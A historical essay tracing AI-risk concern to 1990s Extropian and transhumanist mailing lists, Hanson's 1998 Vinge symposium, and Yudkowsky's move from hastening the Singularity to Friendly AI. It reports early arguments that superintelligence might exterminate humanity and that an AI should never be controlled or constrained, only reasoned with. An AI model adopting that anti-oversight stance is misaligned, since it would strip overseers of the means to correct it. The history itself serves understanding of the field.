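# The Extropian, SL4 and transhumanist networks behind the first AI risk institutions

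## Who are said to be the lone pioneers of AI risk, and what does that leave out?

AI risk is the danger that machines more intelligent than people will kill everyone or permanently take control of the future. Companies, universities and governments now pay researchers to work on it, but twenty-five years ago almost nobody did. Two of the earliest organisations to work on AI risk were the Singularity Institute, an American non-profit that opened in 2000, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which opened at Oxford University in 2005. Most readers learn about each through one person: Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher born in 1979, for the Singularity Institute, and Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher, for FHI.

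On September 12, 2025, The New York Times published a profile of Yudkowsky, *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025). In an Indian reprint, DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, the reporter calls AI safety "a field he more or less invented". The World Science Festival describes Bostrom similarly in *Nick Bostrom*, its speaker biography for an event on April 17, 2026. The organisers write that his work "pioneered many of the ideas that frame current thinking about humanity’s future", and they list the concept of existential risk first. Bostrom's own *Curriculum Vitae* contains nearly the same sentence, so they very probably took it from there.

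Writers who reject the warning can tell its history in much the same way. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in October 2026, the science writer Philip Ball attacks the AI industry for imposing a story about extinction on everyone else. Yet the earliest warning he dates is Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and he calls Yudkowsky the "founder" of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as the Singularity Institute is now called.

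Founder-centred histories like these credit concern about superhuman AI to one or two people. What they leave out sometimes appears only a few lines away. The Times reporter spends half a sentence on the time the young Yudkowsky spent online with "a group of far-out futurists known as the Extropians". Bostrom's short biography doesn't mention transhumanism, the movement to which the Extropians belonged, but at least a dozen entries in the publication list below it have the word in their titles. His list of positions omits the World Transhumanist Association, which he and the philosopher David Pearce founded in 1998. The "unilateralist's curse", the idea that a risky act becomes more likely when any one of many well-meaning people can do it alone, is also listed in the biography among the ideas that Bostrom's work pioneered. He wrote the paper on it with Anders Sandberg and Tom Douglas, who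 are named in the publication list.

The rival network account is that concern about AI risk developed among transhumanists who argued on mailing lists and met at conferences during the 1990s. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were two members of that circle, and the institutions now associated with them also needed co-founders, staff and donors. The modest version of this account is only that the two were not alone. A more ambitious version, that the circle would have produced the warning without them, is much harder to show.

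Among recent journalism, Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, comes fairly close to a network account. Watkins traces Yudkowsky's ideas to a popular book on transhumanism by Ed Regis, to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and to message boards where Yudkowsky mixed with the economist Robin Hanson, "a major influence" on Yudkowsky's ideas and style. In this account, an early technical essay then brought Yudkowsky enough collaborators to found the institute. But Watkins doesn't name the collaborators, and the piece remains a hostile portrait of one man. It also wrongly has Yudkowsky starting the website Less Wrong before the institute, when the site opened later, in 2009.

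### The ideas and the two institutions

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in a 1957 essay. Its current sense owes more to Max More, a British philosopher who moved to Los Angeles in 1987 and in 1990 defined transhumanism as a class of philosophies that aim at a "posthuman condition".

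More's own version of transhumanism was extropianism, which was optimistic and largely libertarian. "Extropy" was meant as the opposite of entropy, or decay, and stood for the growth of order, intelligence and vitality. Extropians looked forward to indefinite lifespans, molecular-scale manufacturing and copying human minds into computers, and some arranged to have their bodies frozen in case future medicine could revive them. More and Tom Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and later the Extropy Institute, which closed in 2006. The movement's email list, Extropians, has run since 1991. Extropians mostly welcomed superhuman machines, so a history that traces the worry about AI to this network, rather than to lone pioneers, has to show where in the network it came from.

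Many of them were waiting for the Singularity, the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes the future radically different and hard to predict. Vinge popularised the idea in 1993. It is easy to confuse with the intelligence explosion, which is older and more specific. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one than people can, its successor could do better again, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good was describing a mechanism, whereas the Singularity is a claim about how the future looks to people living before the change. His argument also assumes that each improvement does not make the next so much harder that the process stalls, which people still dispute.

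Such a process would produce a superintelligence, which Bostrom defined in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. The definition excludes Deep Blue, a computer that was good only at chess. It also excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do more than any single person but are too loosely integrated to count as one intellect.

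An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom set out the concept in a 2002 article. The second half of the definition covers catastrophes that humanity survives. If machines kept a human population alive but shut it out of every decision about the future, that could still be an existential catastrophe. A war that killed billions would not be one if civilisation fully recovered.

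The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence opened in 2000 and took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. FHI ran from 2005 until Oxford closed it in April 2024, with Bostrom as director throughout.

### Four ways of being first

"He was first" can mean that someone was the first to have the idea, develop it in detail, build an institution for it, or persuade outsiders. The sections below test these claims separately, since a person can be first in one sense but not in another.

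The claim to have had the idea first is the easiest to refute, because a single earlier text is enough. Good published the phrase "intelligence explosion" fourteen years before Yudkowsky was born. The Times reporter, in DT Next, writes that Yudkowsky worried about what he "called an ‘intelligence explosion’", which a reader new to the subject would naturally take for Yudkowsky's own phrase. Good's priority on the phrase does not settle who had the idea first, because "the idea" could mean that machines could overtake people and keep going, that this would be dangerous, or that it would be dangerous by default, even if the builders meant well and made no obvious blunder. Good did touch on control, adding that the machine would have to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it in check, but how much credit he deserves for mentioning this condition in passing is partly a matter of taste.

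Developing an idea in detail is a matter of degree, so testing a claim to have done it means comparing what each text adds. Bostrom's 2003 paper goes well beyond a passing remark. It argues that a superintelligence may become unstoppable because of its intellect and the technologies it could develop, so it is crucial that its designers, who choose its original motivations, give it "human-friendly motivations". Bostrom also asks whether people should speed up or slow down the work. But the wording is close to "Friendly AI", the name Yudkowsky was already using for a self-improving AI whose goals stay good for humans, so anyone assigning credit has to ask who had been reading whom. Later vocabulary makes the comparison harder. Bostrom's website describes the paper as being about "what is now called the AI alignment problem". That is a fair description, and "now" signals that the term came later,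 but it encourages people to read the paper as an early entry in a field that did not yet exist.

The Singularity Institute opened five years before FHI, but sources differ on who should get credit for founding it. The Times reporter and Ball both call Yudkowsky MIRI's founder, while the EA Forum's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a short entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, calls him "co-founder". His publisher, Hachette Book Group, is careful not to give him sole credit for the field as a whole. Its *Eliezer Yudkowsky* calls him "one of the founding researchers" of AGI alignment, the study of how smarter-than-human systems think and pursue goals.

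According to Watkins, the institute's original goal was to create a transhuman artificial intelligence. It was not yet an organisation for guarding against one, so the date its purpose changed may matter more than the date it opened.

The best evidence of who persuaded outsiders comes from the outsiders themselves. Bostrom and Yudkowsky are hardly rivals here, because they reached different people. Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, credits Bostrom with bringing AI superintelligence "into the public psyche". The case for Yudkowsky rests on his influence in the technology industry. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called him "critical in the decision to start OpenAI", and in 2010 Yudkowsky introduced the founders of the AI company DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel, who became their first major backer.

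These are strong signs of influence but weaker signs that anyone was persuaded of the danger. Thiel invested in a company that was trying to build advanced AI, which someone could do whether they accepted the whole warning or none of it. The claim needs evidence of what a listener came to believe and when.

### The evidence and how it misleads

The written record of the 1990s and early 2000s is unusually rich because the people involved talked so much by email. A list archive gives each message's date, author and often the replies, and it shows what people believed before anyone knew how things would turn out. It also preserves messages that their senders might prefer to forget, such as a racist email Bostrom sent in the 1990s, which came to light in 2023. Al-Sibai mentions the episode, but the official biographies omit it.

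Archives make frequent posters look important. Someone who wrote ten messages a day takes up more of the record than someone who wrote twice a year but changed many people's minds, and people who read without posting leave no trace. Archives also leave out phone calls, private emails and conversations in conference hotels. A historian who searches them for "Yudkowsky" will mostly find messages by or about him, which can exaggerate his role.

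Tax filings correct some of this. American non-profits above a certain size must report their income, spending and officers each year, so the filings are good evidence of who held a post and how much money there was. But they contain little about ideas, and the public versions usually omit donors' names. Unpaid work, on which a young organisation may largely depend, barely appears in them. They also don't cover FHI, which was part of Oxford University and did not file as an American charity.

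More of the evidence on FHI therefore comes from institutional reports. Organisations write these for funders and superiors, and have reason to count publications, present changes of plan as progress and put the director's name at the front. The reports are still useful for lists of staff and grants. An author who mentions a minor colleague without any motive to do so is probably telling the truth.

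People write memoirs after they know the outcome. Now that AI is central to the economy, an early worry about it looks like foresight, and what the same person believed beforehand seems less important. Journalists can give the same impression. In DT Next, the Times reporter writes that Yudkowsky has spent the last 20 years telling anyone who will listen that building powerful AI is a terrible idea. But the reporter also writes that Yudkowsky moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005, at the start of those 20 years, to pursue friendly AI. Watkins handles this better by separating three stages, in which Yudkowsky was first ecstatic about superhuman intelligence, then thought it could be dangerous but alignable, and finally gave up on alignment.

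Later interviews are also shaped by hindsight, and by then memories have faded. *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, a book with a chapter on Bostrom, tells a story about FHI's origins in which Bostrom captivates the philanthropist James Martin at a university dinner. The book presents this as "FHI lore" and concedes that the details are hazy after two decades. As Bostrom remembers it, there was no single turning point.

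Memories can become unreliable within ten years. In January 2026, someone who had commented on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an appeal for donations, found their Facebook exchanges with Yudkowsky and another MIRI employee from around 2016 to 2018. The commenter then added a correction saying that their earlier recollections had got important details wrong and should be treated as unreliable. Most people who give interviews about the 1990s never check their memories against old messages. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who met the teenage Yudkowsky, told the Times that Yudkowsky apparently believed nobody else alive was clever enough to build AGI, meaning an AI with the full range of human abilities. That may well be accurate, but it is Goertzel's impression of what someone else was thinking, recalled decades later.

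Historians who rely on archives tend to find a network, because archives are full of people talking to each other, while those who rely on interviews tend to find founders, because interviewers seek out famous people, who remember their own part best. Posts and filings should generally take precedence over recollections for dates, sums of money and the wording of ideas. For motives, such as why a donor gave or why a colleague left, recollection may be the only evidence, and it is strongest when two people who have since fallen out remember the same thing.

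## What did the Extropians discuss about superhuman machines in the 1990s?

Throughout the 1990s, Extropians argued about superhuman machines, mostly about how soon they would come, how fast the world would then change, and whether people could turn themselves into something similar. A few wrote plainly that the machines might wipe out humanity. But when Robin Hanson collected thirteen comments on the subject in 1998, mostly from people in or near the movement, none proposed stopping or slowing development.

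### The magazine, the institute and the list

More and Bell began with a magazine, *Extropy*. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), a critical portrait by someone who knew several Extropians, puts its first print run at 50 copies, in August or September 1988. The magazine later had several thousand subscribers and moved to the web in 1997 after 17 printed issues. Reboil's *Extropy*, a list of the magazine's contents, suggests what the editors liked. Simon Levy wrote a seven-part series on neural networks and related methods, and at least four articles were about uploading, or copying minds into computers. Other contributors wrote about electronic cash, privately produced law, ocean colonies, melatonin and monogamy.

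Sources disagree about when More and Bell founded the Extropy Institute. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* gives 1990. Reason's *Extropy Institute Closes* says the institute lasted 17 years, which implies a founding date of about 1989, though the writer may have been counting from the early days of the magazine. Documents from the 1990s point to 1992, the year given in *New Mission Statement and Information* (More, 1997). The magazine announced the launch in its ninth issue, which came out between the eighth, dated to the winter of 1991–92 by *Re: Wanted: Extropia Article* (1998), and the tenth, *Extropy* (1993). More also signed a version of his "Extropian Principles", since reprinted by the Lifeboat Foundation, as the institute's executive director on August 7, 1992. The email list started in 1991, a year before the institute that ran it.

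Goertzel dates the first conference to 1994. The third, held in San Jose in August 1997, drew 165 people and had Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, as keynote speaker. Membership of the institute cost $95 a year, or $30 for students, and included a newsletter, discounts, invitations to parties in California and a place on the email list, which More called the institute's most popular service.

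At first only members and other paying subscribers could use the list. Burch (1998) recalled in *META: List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures* that most of the early participants already knew each other. Around 1995 the list moved to new software and stopped charging, and strangers began to join, though More was still calling it "members-only" in November 1997. In May 1998 the Extropy Institute announced in *META: Extropians list to become two lists* that it planned to keep an open list for all topics and start a separate one for members who wanted to discuss strategy and skip the basics.

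Subscribers had long been expected to skip the basics. In October 1996 the list's manager posted its welcome file, signed by McFadzean and More (McFadzean, 1996, *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*). It described the list to newcomers "not as a forum for debating the basics", and warned that arguments for socialised medicine or for dying naturally at sixty would probably be refuted and then ignored. Subscribers also accepted a private legal code, with the list administrator as judge and an adjudicator for appeals. They were supposed to have read some of the same books, including Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* and Ed Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, which Watkins names as an influence on Yudkowsky.

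These rules kept out people who thought the whole project was wrong. This made the arguments better informed, but it also meant that a critic of building superhuman machines would probably have to come from within the group. The rules did little to reduce the volume of email. In 1993 members tried rating each other's posts and limiting how many anyone could send, and in a 1999 post, *Re: Improving the Extropians list*, a subscriber was still proposing a limit of three posts a day.

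A programmer put a searchable version of the archive online in 2026. It first covered about 130,000 messages, sent by some 2,000 people over roughly eight years. It now covers about 256,000, but the added messages come from the successor list, whose archive starts about a year and a half after the old one stops, so the larger figure is of little use for judging activity in the 1990s. The archive is also probably missing most of what people wrote between 1991 and July 1996, when More told subscribers in *The Extropian Principles* (1996) that the list had just changed servers and that posts were now appearing on the archive.

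### How people arrived

Hanson belonged to the older, private network. From 1984 he got to know the Californian circle around Drexler and Xanadu, a project to build a worldwide system of linked documents long before the web existed. This circle was also close to the magazine *Extropy*, which ran a two-part interview with Mark Miller of Xanadu. Hanson's first article there, on using betting markets to settle scientific disputes, came out in the eighth issue. When he organised the 1998 symposium, he was a health policy researcher at Berkeley and had been writing for Extropians for more than six years.

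Bostrom joined the list in 1995, about when it stopped charging, and Yudkowsky joined in the mid-1990s as a teenager. Neither appears among the magazine's named authors. Hanson could have found this circle without the internet, and in a sense he did, but it's much harder to imagine a Swedish philosophy student and an American teenager who had left school getting into a debate with him and Vinge without the open list. Their arrival within a couple of years of each other also looks less like coincidence given that the list had stopped charging.

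Lists of famous Extropians often include Peter Thiel and Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks. Neither appears among the magazine's contributors or the 34 people Hanson invited to his symposium. Either man could have read the Extropians mailing list without posting, but that possibility is no reason to count him as a member. Assange may be included by mistake because he posted to the Cypherpunks list, a separate cryptography forum that shared some subscribers with the Extropians.

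Goertzel counts the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Kevin Kelly of *Wired* among the well-known people behind the movement. Such people lent it prestige, and some spoke at its events, but they were not necessarily regulars on the mailing list. The regulars included Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden; the programmer Hal Finney; and Alexander "Sasha" Chislenko, who designed online recommendation systems.

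### Hanson's symposium on the Singularity

Vinge had argued in 1993 that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Many Extropians found this exciting, but Hanson thought that their conversations about it wandered over too many topics to make progress. In August 1998 he told the list in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (Hanson 1998) that he had asked 34 people for comments of up to 1,500 words on Vinge's writings, and that 13 had replied. Vinge would answer their comments, and then everyone on the list could join in for two weeks.

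*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists everyone Hanson invited to comment. He invited prominent thinkers, including Minsky, Moravec, Drexler, the physicist Freeman Dyson and I. J. Good, who had proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, but none of these five sent a comment. Of the thirteen people who did, three were science fiction writers and most of the others came from the transhumanist circle. The discussion could have tested Vinge's idea against outside experts, but it became mainly a debate among people who already took the idea seriously.

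Max More doubted that the change would be fast. He was sure that machines would reach human-level intelligence, and he accepted that faster hardware would then make them think faster. But as Vinge himself had pointed out, a dog that thinks very fast still can't play chess. More added that human scientists already have human-level intelligence and had not yet worked out how to raise it. He thought even a real superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and companies. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with big improvements in intelligence taking years, decades or even centuries rather than weeks.

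Hanson made a similar case as an economist. Suppose an engineer's task is to make itself 1% smarter. If the task stays equally hard as the engineer gets smarter, each round goes faster than the last and intelligence explodes. Hanson thought the task would get harder because people make the easiest improvements first. Factory workers improve more slowly as they gain experience. Computers had made chip designers far more productive, but chips were not improving any faster because the designs had also become more difficult. A one-off gain in thinking speed would make the world richer without permanently raising its rate of growth.

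Hanson also rejected Vinge's comparison of humans facing superhumans to goldfish facing humans. He argued that goldfish can't understand people because they can't think abstractly about anything. Since humans can think abstractly, he saw no reason why they couldn't grasp the general nature of a more capable mind. He complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped a lot of clever people from thinking past a certain point.

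Bostrom separated three claims that people were combining under the word "Singularity": that progress would become extremely fast, that someone would create superintelligence, and that nobody could predict what came next. He found the last the weakest. If people could know nothing about the world after the Singularity, they would have no reason to try to make it turn out well. In his view they could know quite a lot. The first superintelligence would probably have whatever values its makers gave it, and it would be powerful enough to reshape the world to fit them. Bostrom called this the "track hypothesis": each plausible set of values defines a track, and once history is on one, it follows that track to the end. To predict the future, people would therefore ask who was likely to build the machine and what those builders would want.

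Yudkowsky, then 18, was the most enthusiastic of the thirteen. He predicted a slow stage, in which slightly superhuman minds begin to disrupt society, and then a runaway stage that might last a fraction of a second. The trigger for the second stage would be a "seed AI", a program that may start well below human intelligence but can rewrite its own code to become more capable. He wore T-shirts printed with "Singularity 2005", a date he described as a target rather than a prediction.

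Vinge replied to each commenter separately and conceded some points. He now claimed only that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and that progress after it would be qualitatively harder to understand than past advances. He said he had never meant that anything would become infinite. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" in reply to Hanson's goldfish argument, only an intuition, and that over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible.

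The open debate began on September 6, and Hanson (1998) noted in *Singularity discussion has begun* that Yudkowsky was one of the first two people to post. Finney, who had not written any of the thirteen comments, now reposted an argument about insects. A butterfly knows almost nothing about people, yet it rightly avoids large animals, since some of them will try to catch it. Humans might likewise predict the few things about superhumans that mattered to them, while missing nearly everything else.

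Finney was more sympathetic than Hanson to the idea of explosive growth. He suggested that computers might soon do most of the world's thinking, and that if their power then grew a thousandfold or a millionfold, the ability to solve problems might grow in step. Hanson answered that even on this assumption the economy would double perhaps every two years, or grow about 41% a year, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. The world economy was then taking roughly two decades to double, ten times as long. Although Hanson was the sceptic, he was willing to discuss growth this fast, and he and Finney disagreed over whether it would count as a Singularity.

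When Hanson complained that Vinge wasn't defending his claims in detail, Yudkowsky (1998) replied in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* that Vinge was busy, and offered to support Vinge's vision with his own analysis. Hanson thought Yudkowsky's assumptions were too unusual to represent Vinge's. But a week later he took up a passage by Yudkowsky, calling it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth.

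In the passage, computers as capable as people take over computer design and need two years to double computing speed. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. These times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), at which point speed would become infinite. If every doubling took two years, growth would be exponential and speed would never become infinite. Hanson replied that doubling times hadn't fallen as more people went into computer research, though he had no figures to hand. He added that nobody would expect twice as many researchers to halve the doubling time.

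Yudkowsky conceded the same day that the scenario wasn't plausible and said he had meant it only to illustrate positive feedback. He based his confidence on his own plans. With computing power equal to a human brain and a "Manhattan Project" to help him, he thought he could build a machine with superhuman scientific abilities within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. He added that others might be able to do it too.

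Hanson had already given up on getting a precise claim out of Vinge. "O.K. Uncle," he wrote on September 16, concluding that by "singularity" Vinge just meant that big changes would come with superhumans. Yudkowsky summed up the fortnight's discussion fairly well in a parody of the King James Bible, in which the Singularity reveals itself to each man according to his profession, so that the mathematician sees models breaking down and the economist sees another industrial revolution. He included himself as a "cognitive engineer" who exalted the Singularity because he loved intelligence.

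More's comment had the most lasting effect, because it prompted Yudkowsky to draft a design for a superhuman AI. More, the founder of extropianism, had asked why a machine with human-level ability should be any better than human scientists at raising its own intelligence. To answer him, Yudkowsky needed a particular machine whose progress he could work through step by step. His draft became "Coding a Transhuman AI". His *Singularity Analysis*, which began as a response to the symposium, quotes More's objection and refers sceptical readers to the details of "the specific seed AI which I analyze". By September 18, his email signature linked to a page for each document.

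A year later, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the list who had founded the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute (Drexler's nanotechnology organisation), where their first money had come from and how they had found volunteers. "I'm sure you can guess why I want to know," he wrote.

### How much of the talk concerned danger?

Vinge noticed that people in his earlier conversations had doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human, whereas the symposium's participants mostly objected to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. He and his critics spent far more effort on that claim, and on speed, than on whether the machines would hurt anyone. Hanson's rules may have exaggerated the imbalance, because he kept asking people to stick to Vinge's concept and leave other topics for later.

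About half of the thirteen commenters mentioned danger. The physicist Michael Nielsen discussed an AI that seizes control of everything humans care about controlling, but he thought this far from certain, since very intelligent beings may not want power and may not need the same resources as people. He pointed out that humans and bacteria could both be said to dominate the Earth. Sandberg considered the related fear that whoever first owned a superintelligent machine would gain unlimited power over everyone else. He thought this unlikely because rival groups and early prototypes would already exist, and he compared the situation to the United States' failure to keep nuclear weapons to itself.

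Vinge asked Sandberg to imagine two countries with military programmes to build a superhuman intellect, each convinced that the first to succeed would win for good. They would spy on each other with ever better technology and take ever bigger chances in the final hours. "That might be a real extinction event," Vinge wrote. He hoped for a slow transition, which he considered much safer, but when he ranked the possibilities for the list on September 15, he judged a very fast one, or "very hard takeoff", the most likely.

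Yudkowsky had thought about extinction too, and accepted it. He didn't know whether superhuman minds would improve their creators or "disassemble us for spare atoms", and he warned readers that if it came to a choice, he would side with the Singularity against humanity. He reasoned that if moral questions have true answers, a superintelligence would be better than people at finding them, so it would exterminate humanity only for a compelling reason. But he acknowledged that if morality is only a product of human evolution, "I could be suicidally wrong".

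His comment also contained safety advice, though it was nearly the opposite of what he later became known for. He called it a "hideously bad idea" to give an AI arbitrary goals, such as serving humans, because the meaning of the words could drift until "serve" meant "exterminate". He argued that elaborate safeguards would only make things worse, and that builders should let the machine reason its way to its own goals and never try to control it except with truthful arguments. He listed forcing arbitrary constraints on AIs alongside nuclear war among the ways civilisations die before they reach the Singularity.

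Danger seems to have received even less attention outside the symposium. The 1996 welcome file lists eleven interests that subscribers shared, starting with life extension. AI is fifth, with no mention of its risks. No article title in *Extropy* contains a warning about intelligent machines. The editors printed two pieces by Julian Simon, an economist known for arguing that fears about overpopulation and scarce resources were mistaken, and a review of his books titled "Economist Against the Apocalyptics". When the British newspaper The Observer (1995) ran a cover story on the movement, More was looking forward to brain implants and robot bodies.

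Some people close to the movement thought that machines would replace humanity and didn't mind. Goertzel quotes a 1993 interview in which Moravec, who wrote for *Extropy*, dismissed a question about the social effects of robots because people were "going to be left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Goertzel found this disturbing. Moravec expected much the same outcome as someone who fears AI today, but they differ mainly in their values. A historian who searched the archive only for predictions of human extinction would miss that difference.

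The network therefore had most of the ideas behind the later warning by 1998, including a runaway machine, an arms race and goals that go wrong. Bostrom came closest to combining them. He wrote that a superintelligence would not necessarily have a humanlike psychology, and that there was nothing implausible about one whose only purpose was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible. But he found it hard to imagine why anybody would build one on purpose, and thought a superintelligence would end up with unintended values only if its makers made a serious mistake. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had yet argued that careful, well-meaning builders would probably make that mistake.

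## How did Yudkowsky's own lists move from hastening the Singularity to making it safe?

Yudkowsky was making that argument by May 2003, on a mailing list he had started. Seven years earlier he had simply wanted the Singularity to come sooner, and for part of the time in between he thought hurrying was the safe thing to do.

### "As fast as possible"

In September 1998 Yudkowsky told the Extropians, in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, that he had borrowed Vinge's *True Names* from a library and read on page 47 that once greater intelligences existed, the world would "pass beyond our understanding". He said he knew at once how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months after reading the book, he published an essay, "Staring into the Singularity". In *Sites*, his November 1996 announcement to the Extropians, the 17-year-old Yudkowsky promised to show how incomprehensible beings smarter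 than humans would be, and how futile it was to discuss life after the Singularity. The essay also offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible.

These ideas support each other. If people can know nothing about what lies beyond the Singularity, they have no grounds for preferring one kind of Singularity to another and can choose only when it happens. The word "interim" suggests that he expected something smarter to work out the permanent meaning later.

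In *LIST* (1999), Yudkowsky announced a new mailing list for "Singularitarians", who were interested in "bringing about the Singularity, as fast as possible". The list almost certainly launched on April 11, 1999, the date given in the announcement, which went out on April 5. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* and the list's own charter both say March 11, but the charter calls that day a Sunday, which fits April 11 and not March 11.

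Yudkowsky had heard three complaints about the Extropians list: too little discussion of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many bad posts. On the new list he approved every subscriber himself. He hoped to attract internet tycoons, science fiction authors and AI researchers, and since the movement seemed to have more brains than money, he was willing to admit "any random millionaire" with a slight interest. Most posts were to be announcements. Opinion articles were allowed one round of response and reply. Anyone who wanted to argue further had to go back to the Extropians list or write a counter-article and wait a week.

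The charter also ruled out debate about whether a future was desirable in principle, and nearly all philosophy, ethics and morality. Yudkowsky called these questions "entirely legitimate" but, for practical reasons, referred them to the Extropians. As a result, people who met to bring about the Singularity were not supposed to discuss there whether it would be good for anyone.

The question still came up on the Extropians list, where a subscriber asked in August 1999 what people meant by surviving the Singularity. Eugene Leitl, another subscriber, answered that the times might get too interesting "for monkeys to survive". "Untrue," Yudkowsky replied. He wrote that all it would take was a worldwide computer network, some open-source code for a self-improving AI and a badly secured nanotechnology laboratory connected to the internet, and everything would be over before anyone had time to panic.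 He meant this as reassurance, though people who fear AI now tell much the same story as a warning.

### Racing nanotechnology

On January 1, 2000, Yudkowsky published *The Plan to Singularity*, which he called the first attempt to sketch a complete path to the Singularity. Human extinction is central to it, but the expected cause is nanotechnology. He feared that molecular-scale manufacturing would produce weapons capable of sterilising the Earth, and wanted a superhuman AI to exist first, powerful enough to prevent this. A seed AI would improve itself until it could "decide what to do next". He set a target date of 2010, preferably 2005, which was his guess at the deadline for beating nanotechnology rather than a forecast.

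Yudkowsky thought a private team would not be enough to move that fast. Volunteers would write the core of the AI as open-source software, as they had with Linux. Companies would then use it to make programming cheaper and more reliable, and their profits would pay for further development. A non-profit, the "Singularity Institute", would fund the first prototype and the final project. He proposed to fight any regulation of AI research or, if that failed, evade it, and he noted that the project might have to move to Australia or even China.

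The plan did not last long. That May, Yudkowsky finished a second version of "Coding a Transhuman AI", the design he had begun for the 1998 symposium, and told the Extropians in *SITE* (2000) that "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." He now believed that a small private team might be able to build a seed AI. By September, when the real Singularity Institute was a few weeks old, he had marked large parts of the *Plan* as obsolete. He no longer thought the open-source project and the AI industry were necessary, but he still wanted to hasten the Singularity.

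He explained his reasons for hurrying in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), a companion document. He argued that someone will eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that people can choose only which comes first. He preferred a superintelligence because it can have a conscience, while a weapon destroys blindly. He also argued that delay would mean more people dying of old age, and he wanted all four of his grandparents to live to see the Singularity. The argument works only if a superintelligence is likely to have a conscience and care about people, since otherwise building one quickly would only change how people die.

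### What Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence would want

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote autobiographical posts for Overcoming Bias, a blog Hanson had started in 2006. The posts are now on LessWrong as a sequence called *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he writes that his younger self, "Eliezer1997", took a "mysterious view of morality" and wanted more than an intuitive argument that a superintelligence would be moral.

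His argument was a kind of wager. If some things really are right and wrong, a superintelligence will probably discover which. If nothing is, then a world in which the machine kills everyone is no worse than the present one. So the builder should go ahead in either case. The wager doesn't account for a machine that understands morality perfectly well but has no motive to act on it, or for the possibility that human lives matter to humans whether or not anything is objectively right or wrong.

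Others had already pointed towards the first gap. Bostrom had argued in 1998 that a superintelligence would probably keep its makers' values, which would mean that it would not find better ones simply by being clever. In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky also mentions having seen arguments that a superhuman AI "would inevitably exterminate humanity". He doesn't say who made them, and he treats them as the view of a rival faction. He argues that because some transhumanists loved nanotechnology and feared AI, while others, like himself, felt the opposite, they should all agree, as a matter of tactics, not to suppress each other's work.

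Yudkowsky revised the surviving text of the *Principles* on April 19, 2001. According to Timelines, he had released the first draft of "Creating Friendly AI", his long treatise on AI safety, the day before. Any passage in the *Principles* that mentions Friendly AI therefore probably shows what he thought in 2001, not at the start of 2000. In one such passage, he recalls a time when he was "sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical". He now rated this as "probably true", but said it was "unknown" whether such ethics would look like kindness or love to a human. He wrote that things had become "a bit more complicated" with the invention of Friendly AI.

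The same document still recommends creating the Singularity as fast as possible. Yudkowsky accepts that superintelligences might have no reason to be fond of people and might break them up for spare atoms. He argues that even a "Shiva-Singularity", one certain to kill everyone, might be a goal all of humanity could share, because dying while creating something better seems less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war. He therefore started working on safety as an addition to his plan to hasten the Singularity, before he had decided that AI was the main danger.

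*Creating Friendly AI*, which reached version 1.0 in June 2001, runs to about 280 pages and carries endorsements from Goertzel and Drexler. As in 1998, Yudkowsky didn't want builders to give the machine a fixed list of goals. But he now thought they had to design it to understand moral questions at least as well as humans do, rather than leave it to work out good goals alone. It would study human minds, separate what all humans share from what varies between individuals, and work towards a form of altruism based mostly on what they share.

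Yudkowsky later judged himself harshly for this period, and the documents largely support him. In a 2008 post about "Eliezer2001", he writes that he should have declared a "Halt, Melt, and Catch Fire" event, meaning that he should have stopped and rethought everything that rested on the failed assumption. Instead, he rehearsed his old arguments against relinquishment, or giving up a dangerous technology. Those arguments all appear in the *Principles* as revised in April 2001, which says that if democracies ban nanotechnology, rogue states and terrorists will develop it, that a law against one technology will lead to laws against the rest, and that suppressing technologies to guide the future is "like trying to steer a car by shooting out the tires".

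But his early certainty was a little less clear-cut than the memoir suggests. He had already admitted in the 1998 symposium that he might be fatally wrong. If he was ever sure, it was probably before that, which fits the name "Eliezer1997". Numbering his past selves also suggests that his views changed abruptly, but in April 2001 he held the old view and much of the new one at the same time.

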